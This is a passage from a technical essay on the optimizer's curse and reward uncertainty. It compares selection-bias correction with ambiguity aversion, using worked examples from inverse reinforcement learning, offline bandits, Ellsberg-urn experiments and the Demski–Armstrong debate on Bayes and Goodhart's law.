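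Brown and colleagues tested a robot that saw one demonstration, which stayed on white squares, and had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out crossed red ones. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior. The plan that maximized expected reward took the shortcut through red. So did a plan that maximized the average total reward in the worst 5% of cases, because white squares might be penalized too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When they measured performance relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious plan avoided red completely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that this baseline makes places the demonstrator never visited count as riskier. The posterior was the same for every plan, so the avoidance came from combining this baseline with the aversion to bad cases.

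In their other example, a factory can replace machine parts or leave them to age. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a long tail of expensive failures. The expected-value plan never replaces a part, while a plan that considers only the worst 1% of cases always replaces parts in the oldest machines. As in the lava example, a long tail of bad outcomes changes an expected-value plan only if it moves the average far enough.

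### Hypotheses that are easy to satisfy

Reward functions also lack a natural unit, which does matter to an expected-value agent. Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a reward function under which an hour of work earns 5 points, and 10% to one under which an hour of different work earns 100. The expected gains are 4.5 and 10 points per hour, so the agent spends all its time on the work rewarded by the function it considers unlikely.

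The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a mixture of reward functions favours hypotheses that are easy to satisfy in this way. He compares the effect to the winner's curse, because the agent puts its effort into the few hypotheses, out of many, that are easy to optimize and not too improbable. If the designer really wants a goal that is hard to achieve, such as helping people flourish, the agent can spend most of its effort on simpler stand-ins.

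The agent is right to do this if the 5 and the 100 measure the same kind of value, because the stakes are then higher under the unlikely hypothesis. If the units are arbitrary, the choice is arbitrary too, and rescaling each hypothesis so that an hour of the best work earns 1 point would make the agent spend all its time on the work favored by the 90% hypothesis. Armstrong thinks this kind of normalization removes the problem, although each standard method adds small distortions. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, β partly determines the scale, because a designer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But the scale of features missing from training comes entirely from the prior.

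Armstrong thinks committing to one hypothesis can be reasonable. In his example, a robot earns a point for each turn it spends on the rewarded square, which is either the left or the right. It gives left a probability of 50.1%, so it goes left and stays there. Even someone who wanted it on the right would have accepted the rule of staying on the more probable side before knowing which side that was, because moving back and forth wastes turns. The result seems wrong for human goals mainly because they have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship does not make up for having no fun. If reward in the working-hours example grew with the square root of the time spent, the agent would give 83% of its time to the unlikely hypothesis and 17% to the other.

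### Recent planners

Later work on reward posteriors has mostly used risk-averse planners. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure to the posterior at each step of the planning calculation, and covers uncertainty about both rewards and how the environment behaves.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the cost of computing the posterior. Their method, QVIRL, learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. It trains a network to represent a joint normal distribution over Q*(s, a), the true values that Q-learning tries to estimate. It then recovers the rewards from

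R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

which avoids solving a new planning problem for every hypothesis. The method can learn from the raw screen images of Atari games.

QVIRL models an expert who knows the true reward, so the maximum in that formula can overstate what an uncertain agent can expect to earn. Suppose each of two actions is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, independently of the other. The expert can choose the better action and gets 7.5 on average, while an agent that has to choose without knowing the reward gets 5. Using the expert's average to forecast what the agent will earn would bring back the optimizer's curse.

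Bajgar and colleagues give a small modern version of the lava case. A robot knows the reward of every square except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After one demonstration, a robot that plans with the posterior mean cuts through the unknown square, because it values that move at 8.0 and going around at 5.2. A second robot uses a lower confidence bound, scoring the square at its mean minus two standard deviations. It values the move through the square at only 2.7 and goes around. With their discount factor of 0.8, the square's posterior mean would have to be about 3.5 points lower before the first robot went around too.

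They also tested their method on 100 random grid worlds, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best possible policy scored 100. For reference, they used a slower sampling method that closely approximates the posterior. The plan with the highest expected reward under this reference posterior was forecast to score 112.1 but scored 75.4 under the true rewards. An exact posterior with the right prior should show no such gap before scaling. Scaling may explain some of the gap, because it depends on each world's true reward. The prior was also slightly wrong, because it didn't account for episodes ending at the tenth of squares with the highest rewards. Its expected rewards for the other squares were therefore too high.

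Optimizing for the worst tenth of cases lowered the reference method's posterior expected score from 112.1 to 107.7 and raised its average in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL's posterior, the same change lowered the expected score much more, from 106.4 to 89.6, and barely raised the average in the worst tenth, from 49.0 to 49.7. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean, and a planner that optimizes for bad cases relies on the tails.

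## Telling the correction apart from ambiguity aversion

A designer who knows an agent's posterior mean for an action can split the agent's discount into two parts:

raw score − final score = (raw score − posterior mean) + (posterior mean − final score).

The raw score minus the posterior mean is the selection-bias correction. The posterior mean minus the final score is further aversion.

For example, suppose an agent scores the familiar action A and the unfamiliar action B by a lower confidence bound, set one posterior standard deviation below the posterior mean:

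| Action | Raw score | Posterior mean | Final score | Correction | Further aversion | Correction as share of discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | −0.29 | 2.4 | 0.89 | 73% |

The agent takes 3.29 points off B and 0.75 off A. Most of B's discount is correction, and the part due to ambiguity aversion is only twice as large for B as for A. An observer who saw only the total discounts might think the agent strongly dislikes unfamiliar actions.

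The correction's share of the discount rises with the score, because the correction grows while the further aversion depends only on the noise and the prior. For B, the further aversion stays at 0.89, so the correction makes up 47% of the discount at a score of 1 and 84% at a score of 6. A larger multiplier lowers the correction's share, which falls to 57% for B and 25% for A when the bound is two standard deviations below the mean.

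The split between correction and aversion also depends on the prior. If true values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, B's posterior mean would be 1.5, and the correction would be about half of the discount under the one-deviation bound. A sufficiently pessimistic prior can account for the whole discount without any aversion. An expected-value maximizer whose prior had a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.70 would value A at 0.75 and B at −0.29, the same values the bound gives.

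A designer can tell these two agents apart by changing B's score to 1. The agent with the bound would then value B at −0.69, and the agent with the gloomy prior at −0.51. The slope of the final score against the raw score shows how much the agent shrinks, and therefore how widely it thinks true values vary. In the normal model, the designer can work out the agent's prior mean, prior standard deviation and multiplier from three final scores, if two share a noise level and the third has a different one. The designer still wouldn't know whether the agent's prior is right.

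### Choices that separate the explanations

Sometimes a designer can see only what the agent chooses, and most choices fit several explanations. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B may only be correcting for the optimizer's curse, or it may be strongly averse to uncertainty.

One test is to offer the agent two actions with equal posterior means but different posterior standard deviations. If B scored 6, its posterior mean would be 1.2, the same as A's, but its posterior standard deviation would still be twice as large. An expected-value maximizer would be indifferent, so any bonus on B, however small, would make it choose B. An agent using the one-deviation bound would value A at 0.75 and B at 0.31, and would need a bonus of more than 0.45 to choose B.

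Holding out for that bonus shows a dislike of spread, which could be risk aversion rather than ambiguity aversion. To find out which, the designer can offer a lottery with stated odds and the same mean and spread as B. An ambiguity-averse agent would prefer the lottery to B, but a risk-averse agent would not. Using a bound calculated from a single posterior is therefore a form of risk aversion, because the agent uses only one set of probabilities.

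Scores below the prior mean provide another test. If A scored −1.5 and B scored −3, shrinkage would raise the scores to −1.2 and −0.6, so an expected-value maximizer would prefer B. A lower confidence bound pulls B back down, and prefers A if its multiplier is above about 1.34. The high and low scores together distinguish three kinds of agent:

| Agent | A at 1.5 or B at 3 | A at −1.5 or B at −3 |
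|---|---|---|
| Trusts raw scores | B | A |
| Maximizes posterior mean | A | B |
| Uses a bound two standard deviations below the mean | A | A |

An agent with a multiplier of 1 would make the same choices as the agent that maximizes the posterior mean, so this test detects only fairly strong aversion.

A strict preference for randomizing is harder to explain as a correction for the optimizer's curse. Suppose action X is worth 4 under one reward hypothesis and 0 under another, while Y is worth 0 under the first and 4 under the second. Each action has a worst-case value of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 2 on average under both hypotheses, so a worst-case agent strictly prefers the toss, as it does when choosing a colour in Ellsberg's unknown urn. An expected-value maximizer gains nothing from the toss, and neither does an agent with ordinary risk aversion, because the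 toss's expected utility is the average of the two actions' expected utilities. The toss helps the worst-case agent only if it evaluates the worst case beforehand, because once the coin has landed, the agent is left with X or Y, and either has a worst-case value of 0.

Finally, the designer can rescore each action the agent chose. As in sample splitting, new scores that are unbiased and have independent errors average out to those actions' true value. Among actions like B that scored 3, the new scores would average 0.6, so the old score was 2.4 too high. The agent's final score is 0.89 below that average, and this further reduction is ambiguity aversion.

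This method measures the split without assuming a prior, but it needs many fresh scores. Scores for such actions would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the designer would need about 120 to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.2. Running the same reward model again would not work if it repeated its original errors. A prior that is too low can also cause a gap between the fresh scores and the agent's values.

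The agent's reaction to a new score also helps tell the two apart. Suppose B's new score is 0.6, equal to its posterior mean. An expected-value maximizer still values B at 0.6, because the mean hasn't changed. The agent with the one-deviation bound raises its value for B from −0.29 to −0.22, because the extra score has reduced its uncertainty.

### Caution as a response to noisy estimates

Compte and Postlewaite model both kinds of discount together. An agent chooses between an easy option, whose value it learns exactly, and a hard option, whose value it can only estimate with error. It does not know the distribution of values and errors. It considers only two rules and knows which works better on average. The naive rule is to treat the estimate as the true value. The cautious rule is to pick the hard option only if its estimated value exceeds the easy option's by more than a fixed margin.

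The two rules choose differently only when the hard option leads by less than the margin, so the cautious rule is better if the easy option is the better choice in those cases. To find when this holds, Compte and Postlewaite assume that the easy option's true advantage is normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and that the error is normally distributed with variance σ². The agent's utility from a value v is −e^(−λv), where a larger λ means more risk aversion and the agent approaches risk neutrality as λ approaches zero.

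Their proof contains a break-even lead. Rearranged, it says that the hard option is the better choice only if its estimated lead exceeds

σ²m/τ² + λσ²/2.

The term σ²m/τ² is the selection-bias correction, the estimated lead at which the two options have equal posterior means. The term λσ²/2 is the extra lead a risk-averse agent requires. With τ = 1, σ = 2, m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the correction accounts for 2 points of the required lead and risk aversion for 1.

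Compte and Postlewaite state in Proposition 2 that if λ + 2m/τ² is positive, the cautious rule does better than the naive rule when the noise is large enough and worse when it is small enough. With the values of m, τ and λ above and a margin of 1, a noise variance of 1.33 is enough for the cautious rule to do better.

Noise can be a reason for caution in two cases. If the options are equally good on average (m = 0), it is a reason only when the agent is risk-averse. If the agent is risk-neutral, it is a reason only when the easy option is better on average. In that case the agent tends to pick the hard option when the error is positive, which is a selection bias. When the estimates are extremely noisy, the naive rule is close to a random choice, and the agent does better by leaning towards the option with the higher average.

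If the hard option were better on average, the correction would favour it instead, which an aversion to uncertainty would never do.

The agent must also know which option is harder to evaluate. Compte and Postlewaite note that if the labels "easy" and "hard" were attached at random, the naive rule would be best. They use the model to reinterpret several supposed biases. Someone who sticks with the status quo may be favouring the option that is easier to evaluate, and someone who neglects the future may be giving less weight to consequences that are harder to estimate. In a version of the model with a risk-neutral agent, giving less weight to noisy estimates of these consequences improves the average result.

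Compte and Postlewaite explain Ellsberg's urn choices by noise and risk aversion. On their account, people estimate the value of a bet on the unknown urn with more error because the bet is vague, and risk-averse people avoid it because of that error. They cite a 1995 study by Fox and Tversky, in which people offered substantially less for the vague bet than for the clear one only when they saw the two together. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that people notice the vagueness only when they have a clear bet to compare it with.

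Ordinary risk aversion is not enough for this explanation, however. The expected utility of a bet that pays 100 dollars or nothing depends only on the average chance of winning. If that average is one half, the unknown urn is as good as the known one, however uncertain the person is about the mix. A person who favours the known urn must either expect to win less than half the time with the unknown urn or dislike that the bet's worth varies with the mix, in addition to disliking a loss. Disliking that variation is very close to ambiguity aversion.

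### What experiments on people show

The optimizer's curse does not explain Ellsberg's result either. The subject may bet on either colour and isn't picking the highest of many noisy estimates. If the subject knows nothing about the mix, the chosen colour wins half the time on average. If the subject has a noisy hint and follows it, the chosen colour wins slightly more than half the time. The subject may overestimate that advantage, but after a full correction the unknown urn would still be at least as good as the known one, unless somebody had rigged the unknown urn.

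Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023), in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, tested whether ambiguity aversion comes from difficulty with probabilities. They recruited 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin and 125 social science students at Bocconi University. Each subject chose a winning colour and bet on the colour of a card from several decks. A win paid 200 euros to an actuary and 20 euros to a student, but only one actuary in ten played for real money.

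The experimenters found the sure amount that each subject considered as good as each bet. They compared these amounts with the value of a bet on a deck that was half red and half black. The average reductions were as follows:

| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal odds | −1% | 1% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with equal odds | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, with unknown odds | 12% | 13% |
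| 25% red or 75% red, with unknown odds | 11% | 18% |
| Any mix of 100 cards | 19% | 19% |

The students disliked the two-stage bet with known odds and the actuaries barely marked it down, but both groups marked down Ellsberg's bet by 19%. The cleanest comparison is between the two bets on decks that were all one colour, which are equally simple and differ only in whether the subject knows the odds. Subjects marked the bet down by about zero when they knew the odds and by 12% or 13% when they didn't.

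Aydogan and colleagues also found that, among actuaries, each extra percentage point of aversion to unknown odds in the simple bets was associated with 0.74 points more aversion to Ellsberg's bet, compared with 0.43 points among students. A dislike of complexity helped predict the students' choices but not the actuaries'.

These results count against the idea that people avoid the unknown urn because they find the calculation hard. They are weaker evidence against Compte and Postlewaite's account, which treats vagueness and complexity as separate sources of noise. But an actuary can easily work out that a freely chosen colour has an even chance on average, so it is hard to see what estimation error could still cause a 19% reduction.

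Other experiments suggest that people are reacting to the person who filled the urn. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that the experimenter usually knows the mix and the subject doesn't. People have good reason to be wary of betting against someone better informed. When other subjects filled the urn, which removed the experimenter's advantage, Chen's subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

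Evidence from similar designs is mixed. Chen reports that Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also had fellow subjects fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets filled theirs by dropping balls through an irregular board of nails that scattered them unpredictably. Most of their subjects were still ambiguity-averse, at about the usual rate. Chen suspects that telling those subjects the aim was to make the contents unpredictable may have made them wary.

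Reputation may matter too. Rasmusen's *Career Concerns and Ambiguity Aversion* (2010) models someone, such as a doctor, choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose rate the doctor must estimate. The new treatment's success rate is either 30% or 70%. A talented doctor identifies the right rate 90% of the time and an untalented one 60% of the time, but nobody knows whether the doctor is talented.

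If the doctor judges the new treatment to be the good kind, it has a 60% chance of success. Observers start with a 50% belief that the doctor is talented. They raise it to 55% after a success and lower it to 42.5% after a failure, so their expected belief remains 50%. A doctor who is risk-averse about reputation will therefore prefer an old treatment that also has a 60% success rate. Rasmusen adds that doctors who knew they were talented would prefer the ambiguous treatment, because it would give them a chance to prove their talent.

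Suspicion or concern for reputation could make an agent look ambiguity-averse even if it has no basic preference for known probabilities. Neither is a correction for the optimizer's curse, so human behaviour in these experiments is poor evidence about how much of a discount on proxy rewards is justified.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

A designer who finds further aversion in an agent may want to know whether it is defensible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that it leads to choices that would embarrass a rational person. Their examples use an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportions. If a winning bet pays 10 points, an agent that values each bet by its expected payoff under the worst possible mix values a bet on black at 3.33 and a bet on red at 0. If both bets also pay on yellow, the order reverses. "Red or yellow" is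 worth 6.67 because it always covers eighty balls, while "black or yellow" is worth only 3.33.

Suppose the agent already holds a ticket that pays on yellow and must add either red or black. It plans to add red. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it for free whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds, so the agent will now prefer black. It will then end up with the combination it valued at only 3.33 beforehand. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 3.33 points to avoid the information.

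An agent can avoid this problem by sticking to its original plan, but then costs it has already paid affect its choices. Suppose the yellow ticket costs 3 points. The agent buys it, since 6.67 − 3 is more than the 3.33 it could get from black alone, and plans to add a bet on red. At 4 points, it does not buy the ticket and plans to bet on black. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, the ticket is worthless, and the agent faces the same choice whether or not it bought the ticket. Yet it bets on red if it did and on black if it did not.

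Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy to support their view that the original urn choices are a misapplied habit. In that experiment, 96% of the subjects who correctly reduced two-stage lotteries to simple ones were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were ambiguity-averse. The study of actuaries by Aydogan and colleagues weakens this argument, because 15 of the 35 actuaries who were not neutral towards ambiguity valued the two-stage bets correctly.

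Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that the examples show trade-offs, not irrationality. Someone who wants to allow every attitude to ambiguity can keep only one of two other attractive properties: consequentialism (choosing only on the basis of what can still happen) or dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best at the start). The agent that responds to sunk costs has given up consequentialism, and the agent that refuses information has given up dynamic consistency.

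Siniscalchi argues that the agent in the urn example isn't averse to information as such. It pays to remain ignorant because it has no other way to bind its later choice. If it could commit to adding red, it would have no reason to refuse the information. He agrees with critics that a person should be willing to revise preferences after thinking about their consequences, but says that someone who does this and keeps the same preferences has met that requirement. He does accept the critics' objection to agents that fail to foresee their own change of mind, because such agents can end up with less in every possible case.

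Some people keep ambiguity-averse preferences after reflection. Chen mentions a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of subjects still made ambiguity-averse choices after being advised about the paradox. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a stronger test than advice about a single choice, which is to confront people with the consequences for later choices.

Even if Siniscalchi is right that such an agent is rational, a designer may not want an AI system that gives something up to avoid learning about its reward. A Bayesian expected-value maximizer wouldn't do this, because free information never lowers the average value of its best choice. Offering free information is therefore another way to detect ambiguity aversion, since a selection-bias correction cannot explain a refusal.

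### When penalizing uncertainty raises regret

A lower confidence bound can also be the wrong tool for a perfectly reasonable goal. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, studied an agent that must choose an action from a fixed set of past data, without collecting more. The data and a prior give it a posterior over the value of each action. Their target is high-confidence regret, which is the smallest number ε such that

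P(value of the best action − value of the chosen action ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.1, this is the level that the agent's regret stays below with 90% probability.

Their main example has one action of known value and several uncertain ones with higher posterior means. Suppose the safe action is worth exactly 0, and each uncertain action has an independent normal posterior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower confidence bound with a multiplier slightly above 1 puts the uncertain actions just below zero, so it chooses the safe action. The high-confidence regret at δ = 0.1 is then:

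| Number of uncertain actions | Choose the safe action | Choose one uncertain action | Choose among the uncertain actions at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.2 |

With one uncertain action, the penalty multiplies the regret by eight. The safe action has no downside, but the agent gets nothing from it when the uncertain action would have turned out well. With ten uncertain actions, the agent will probably miss the best one whichever it picks, so the penalty makes less difference. Randomizing helps because, in the last column, the policy is judged by its average value over the random choice, which is much less uncertain than the value of any single action.

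Petrik and colleagues prove that for problems of this kind, a large enough multiplier gives higher regret than choosing by posterior mean. The difference grows in proportion to the uncertainty, so it can be arbitrarily large.

They compared several methods on simulated problems with 5 to 100 actions, averaging over 100 runs. Choosing by posterior mean consistently had lower high-confidence regret than FlatOPO, an existing lower-bound method. Their own method, which minimizes an upper limit on the regret and can randomize, generally did best, especially when the posterior was very uncertain.

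FlatOPO is an extreme case of pessimism. Its formula gives a multiplier of about 7.6 in Petrik and colleagues' problems with five independent actions and 24 in those with fifty, so its poor results are weak evidence about a multiplier of 1 or 2. But they also tried other multipliers and found none that beat the posterior mean.

The result also depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is to minimize average regret, the agent should choose by posterior mean. The average value of the best action is the same whatever the agent does, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average reward. In the example, choosing the safe action raises average regret by 1 point, however many uncertain actions there are.

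Bounds suit a designer who wants to guarantee a level of reward. With a normal posterior, the level that an action reaches with probability 1 − δ is

posterior mean − z · posterior standard deviation,

where z is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. This is a lower confidence bound with a multiplier of 1.28. By this measure, the safe action guarantees 0 and an uncertain action only −0.28, so the safe action is the right choice. The same calculation gives 0.63 for A and −0.55 for B.

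A designer who cannot tolerate a bad outcome might reasonably use such a bound and accept a lower average outcome. Petrik and colleagues assume that the agent has the right posterior, so their result doesn't show whether a penalty is worth using to guard against a bad prior.

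## Deciding how much pessimism to add when the prior may be wrong

If an agent chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, its expected disappointment is provably zero under its own prior, even if that prior is absurd. But the value it actually gets depends on how true values are distributed in the world.

In the earlier case of 100 candidates with a prior mean of zero and τ = σ = 1, the winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77 on average. An agent that assumes τ = 2 keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the score, so it forecasts 2.84 and overestimates the winner by 1.06. In general, an agent that keeps a fraction b′ of the score's distance from the prior mean, when the right fraction is b, misjudges the winner by (b′ − b) times that distance.

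| Assumed τ | Fraction of score kept | Forecast for the winner | Forecast minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| No correction | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Halving τ causes an error of the same size as doubling it, but in the opposite direction. The agent with the wide prior would give up a fallback certain to be worth 2 for a candidate worth 1.77. If the fallback were worth only 1, the agent with the narrow prior would still choose it over the same candidate. A penalty on uncertain actions would help the first agent and harm the second, so the possibility that the prior is wrong is not by itself a reason for pessimism.

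A wrong τ can also change the ranking when the noise is unequal. Under the right prior, the unfamiliar action B has to score four times as much as the familiar action A to be the better choice. An agent that assumes τ = 2 would choose B at 1.9 times A's score, and one that assumes τ = 0.5 would require 8.5 times A's score.

### Detecting a wrong prior

The designer can detect some mistakes from the scores. An agent that assumes τ = 2 and σ = 1 expects the scores to have a variance of 5, but their variance is about 2. With 100 scores, that is more than four standard errors below the expected value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* recommends this kind of check, in which the designer simulates data from the fitted model and looks at whether the real data are unusual in comparison.

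Other mistakes don't show up in the scores. An agent that assumed τ² = 1.6 and σ² = 0.4 would also keep 80% of each score, and it would predict the variance of 2 exactly. The designer could catch this error only by learning the true value of some actions or by scoring the same actions twice with independent errors.

The same paper simulated the damage from a prior that is too narrow or in the wrong place. The analysis assumed effects centred on zero, but the simulated effects averaged above zero. As the true average rose, a fixed normal prior did worse because it pulled good results down too far. When the effects had very heavy tails, the fixed prior did worse than no correction.

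The paper's hybrid method limits this damage by setting the prior variance to (x² + τ²)/4, where x is the score's distance from a prior mean of zero. With τ = σ = 1, it subtracts 0.86 from a score of 3 and only 0.38 from a score of 10, while the fixed prior subtracts 1.5 and 5. The paper's authors at Meta compared the methods on 167 experiments that the company had later repeated on new samples. The fixed prior's estimates were 12% closer to the repeat results than the raw estimates, and the hybrid's were 21% closer.

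The drawback of this protection is that if the true values really are normal with τ = 1, the hybrid method keeps 77% of a winning score of 3.55 and overestimates the winner by about 0.97, nearly as much as the agent that assumed τ = 2. The method also depends on normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it would rely on extreme scores when they are the least reliable.

### The curse one level up

A stronger argument for pessimism applies when the agent's posterior means are wrong by different amounts for different actions. Let p be an action's posterior mean under the right prior, and suppose the agent calculates p + e instead, where the error e averages zero and is independent across actions. Picking the highest p + e brings back the optimizer's curse, with posterior means in place of raw scores. If p has standard deviation ω and e has standard deviation s, and both are normal,

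expected disappointment = m(n) · s² / √(ω² + s²).

For example, suppose the designer guesses a separate prior mean for each of the 100 candidates. The right prior mean is always zero, but the guesses vary with a standard deviation of 1. With b = 0.5, each posterior mean includes half of the guess, so s = 0.5, while ω is 0.71. The chosen candidate's posterior mean averages 2.17 and its true value averages 1.45, so the agent overestimates it by 0.72 on average. The agent also gets about 0.3 less than it would have with the right prior.

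The errors are larger for actions with noisier scores, because the agent relies more on the prior there. Suppose the agent compares fifty familiar actions like A and fifty unfamiliar ones like B, again with guessed prior means. A fifth of each guess ends up in the posterior mean of a familiar action, and four-fifths in that of an unfamiliar one:

| | Highest posterior mean in the group | True value of that action |
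|---|---|---|
| Familiar actions | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| Unfamiliar actions | 2.06 | 0.49 |

The best action in each group looks equally good to the agent, but the familiar one is worth four times as much. A lower confidence bound set one posterior standard deviation below the mean would subtract 0.45 from the familiar action's posterior mean and 0.89 from the unfamiliar one's, so the agent would choose the familiar action. An agent that isn't averse to uncertainty would want this change too. If it knew how far off the guesses are, it could shrink its posterior means a second time, keeping 95% of the mean for familiar actions and 24% for unfamiliar ones.

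A group at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, calls this problem a second-level Goodhart's law in its *AISC team report* (2023). An agent that cannot work out the ideal posterior maximizes an estimate of it, which is another proxy. The agent could put a prior on the errors in its first prior, but that prior could also be wrong. The group doubts that further levels help. It argues that the agent's beliefs should already contain everything it knows, so if another level improves them, the agent did a poor job the first time.

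A prior over priors averages out to a single prior before any data arrive, so it helps only when the agent has data that can revise it. Suppose an agent gives even odds to τ = 1 and τ = 2, and the truth is τ = 1. After a single score of 3.5, it would wrongly favour τ = 2 by about four to one. After 100 scores with a variance of 2, it would favour τ = 1 by about seven million to one. Another level is therefore worth adding as long as the designer has evidence about it, because without evidence the agent is relying on a guess.

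### Worse than chance with nine coins

Charity evaluators have argued over the same weakness. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, started a debate among effective altruists about whether Smith and Winkler's remedy works in practice. One critic gave an example with coins, shown here with specific numbers.

An agent wants the coin that lands heads most often. It has nine coins and knows which one lands heads 70% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the agent doesn't know this and considers every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. It flips each of the eight twice. Under its prior, a coin that lands heads on all k flips has a posterior mean of (k + 1)/(k + 2). Two heads therefore give 75%, so the agent prefers a coin that lands heads twice to the 70% coin.

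The agent picks the 70% coin only if none of the eight fair coins lands heads twice, which has probability 0.75⁸, or 10.0%. A random choice would find it 11.1% of the time. With twenty coins, the figures are 0.4% and 5%. Without any flips, the agent would have valued the unknown coins at 50% and chosen correctly every time. More flips per coin help. With ten flips each, the agent picks the right coin out of nine 64% of the time, but with 100 coins it again does worse than chance.

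A defender of the remedy replied that the problem was the prior. Someone who knows that coins are usually fair might put 95% of the probability on exactly one half and spread the rest evenly. Two heads would then raise the posterior mean only to about 52%, so the agent would choose the 70% coin. The critic answered that people facing unfamiliar choices often lack such knowledge, and that their priors will nearly always be wrong in some way.

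Both are right about the example, but having many coins also lets the agent find its mistake. Its prior implies that a third of the coins will land heads once and tails once. About half of the fair coins do, and with 99 of them the difference is about three and a half standard errors. The agent would notice this if it learned its prior from all the coins, but not if it treated each coin separately. Comparing more candidates is therefore most dangerous for an agent that never revises its prior.

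### Demski and Armstrong on Bayes and Goodhart

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2019) withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart. Bayes' rule removes "predictable" disappointment by definition if the word means predicted by the agent's own prior. Demski wants a stronger property, calibration, which means that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. An agent that is certain of τ = 2 lacks this property. It can still value the next action at 2.84 after a thousand actions that it valued at 2.84 turned out to be worth 1.77.

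Bayesian guarantees usually need realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world it is modeling. Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees. Calibrated learning doesn't need realizability, and Demski thinks it handles regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does. But it offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, because an agent can't calibrate itself on extreme cases it has rarely seen.

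Demski also doubts that averaging over many imperfect reward functions makes it safe to optimize hard, since the average is itself an imperfect reward function. Even giving the true function a large weight may not prevent a bad choice. Suppose the true function has a weight of 40%, the others share 60%, and each runs from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on the others averages 0.6. A plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0.3 on the others averages 0.58, so the agent chooses the first plan. Only a weight above one half guarantees that the true function influences the choice. Demski grants that the worst case is unlikely, because plausible hypotheses fit the same evidence and tend to agree.

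Armstrong replied in the comments that realizability is necessary, but that he defines human preferences as the output of a particular procedure, which puts the right answer among the hypotheses by construction. He added that the agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as it will recognize each one when it meets it. He also pointed out that the threshold of one half assumes the true reward is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it.

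Suppose that under one hypothesis, the agent loses 10 points if some vital good gets less than a tenth of all resources. Under the other hypotheses, moving that last tenth elsewhere gains 0.1 points. Even if the first hypothesis has a weight of only 2%, moving the tenth loses 0.2 points on average and gains 0.098, so the agent leaves it where it is.

Demski agreed that such information helps, but was unsure whether it removes the problem entirely. He preferred to look for assumptions about how much the hypotheses agree, and admitted that the ones he had were not enough.

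Armstrong, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, later used the argument against worst-case rules. If a designer has a good reason to think that taking the minimum over reward functions will avoid some problem, the designer can include that problem in the Bayesian average as a large loss with some probability. The average can then weigh the problem against other gains, which a minimum can't do. In one of his examples, one vital quantity is already below zero, and the worst-case agent would let every other vital quantity fall to just above zero in return for a tiny chance of raising that one.

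Armstrong concedes that people may be bad at estimating their own biases, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice than a sophisticated average. A commenter gave a different reason for using the minimum: if an enemy has placed landmines where they will do the most harm, a driver should plan for the worst arrangement. This reason doesn't apply to ordinary errors in a proxy reward, because no enemy placed them.

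### When every hypothesis is wrong

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, February 2026) gives an example of how badly a model can fail when the truth is not among its hypotheses. The benefit of a treatment rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the dose increases from 0 to t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is (1 + t₀)/2, so the analyst recommends the maximum dose.

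If t₀ = 0.99, the analyst predicts a benefit of 0.995 from a dose whose benefit is 0. The line's mean squared error is still only 0.0033, about 4% of the variance in benefits, because the line has large errors only for the top 1% of doses. Sample splitting doesn't help, since both halves of an unlimited data set give the same line. A penalty based on posterior uncertainty wouldn't help either, because a Bayesian who considered only straight lines through the origin would be certain of the slope, and the penalty would be zero.

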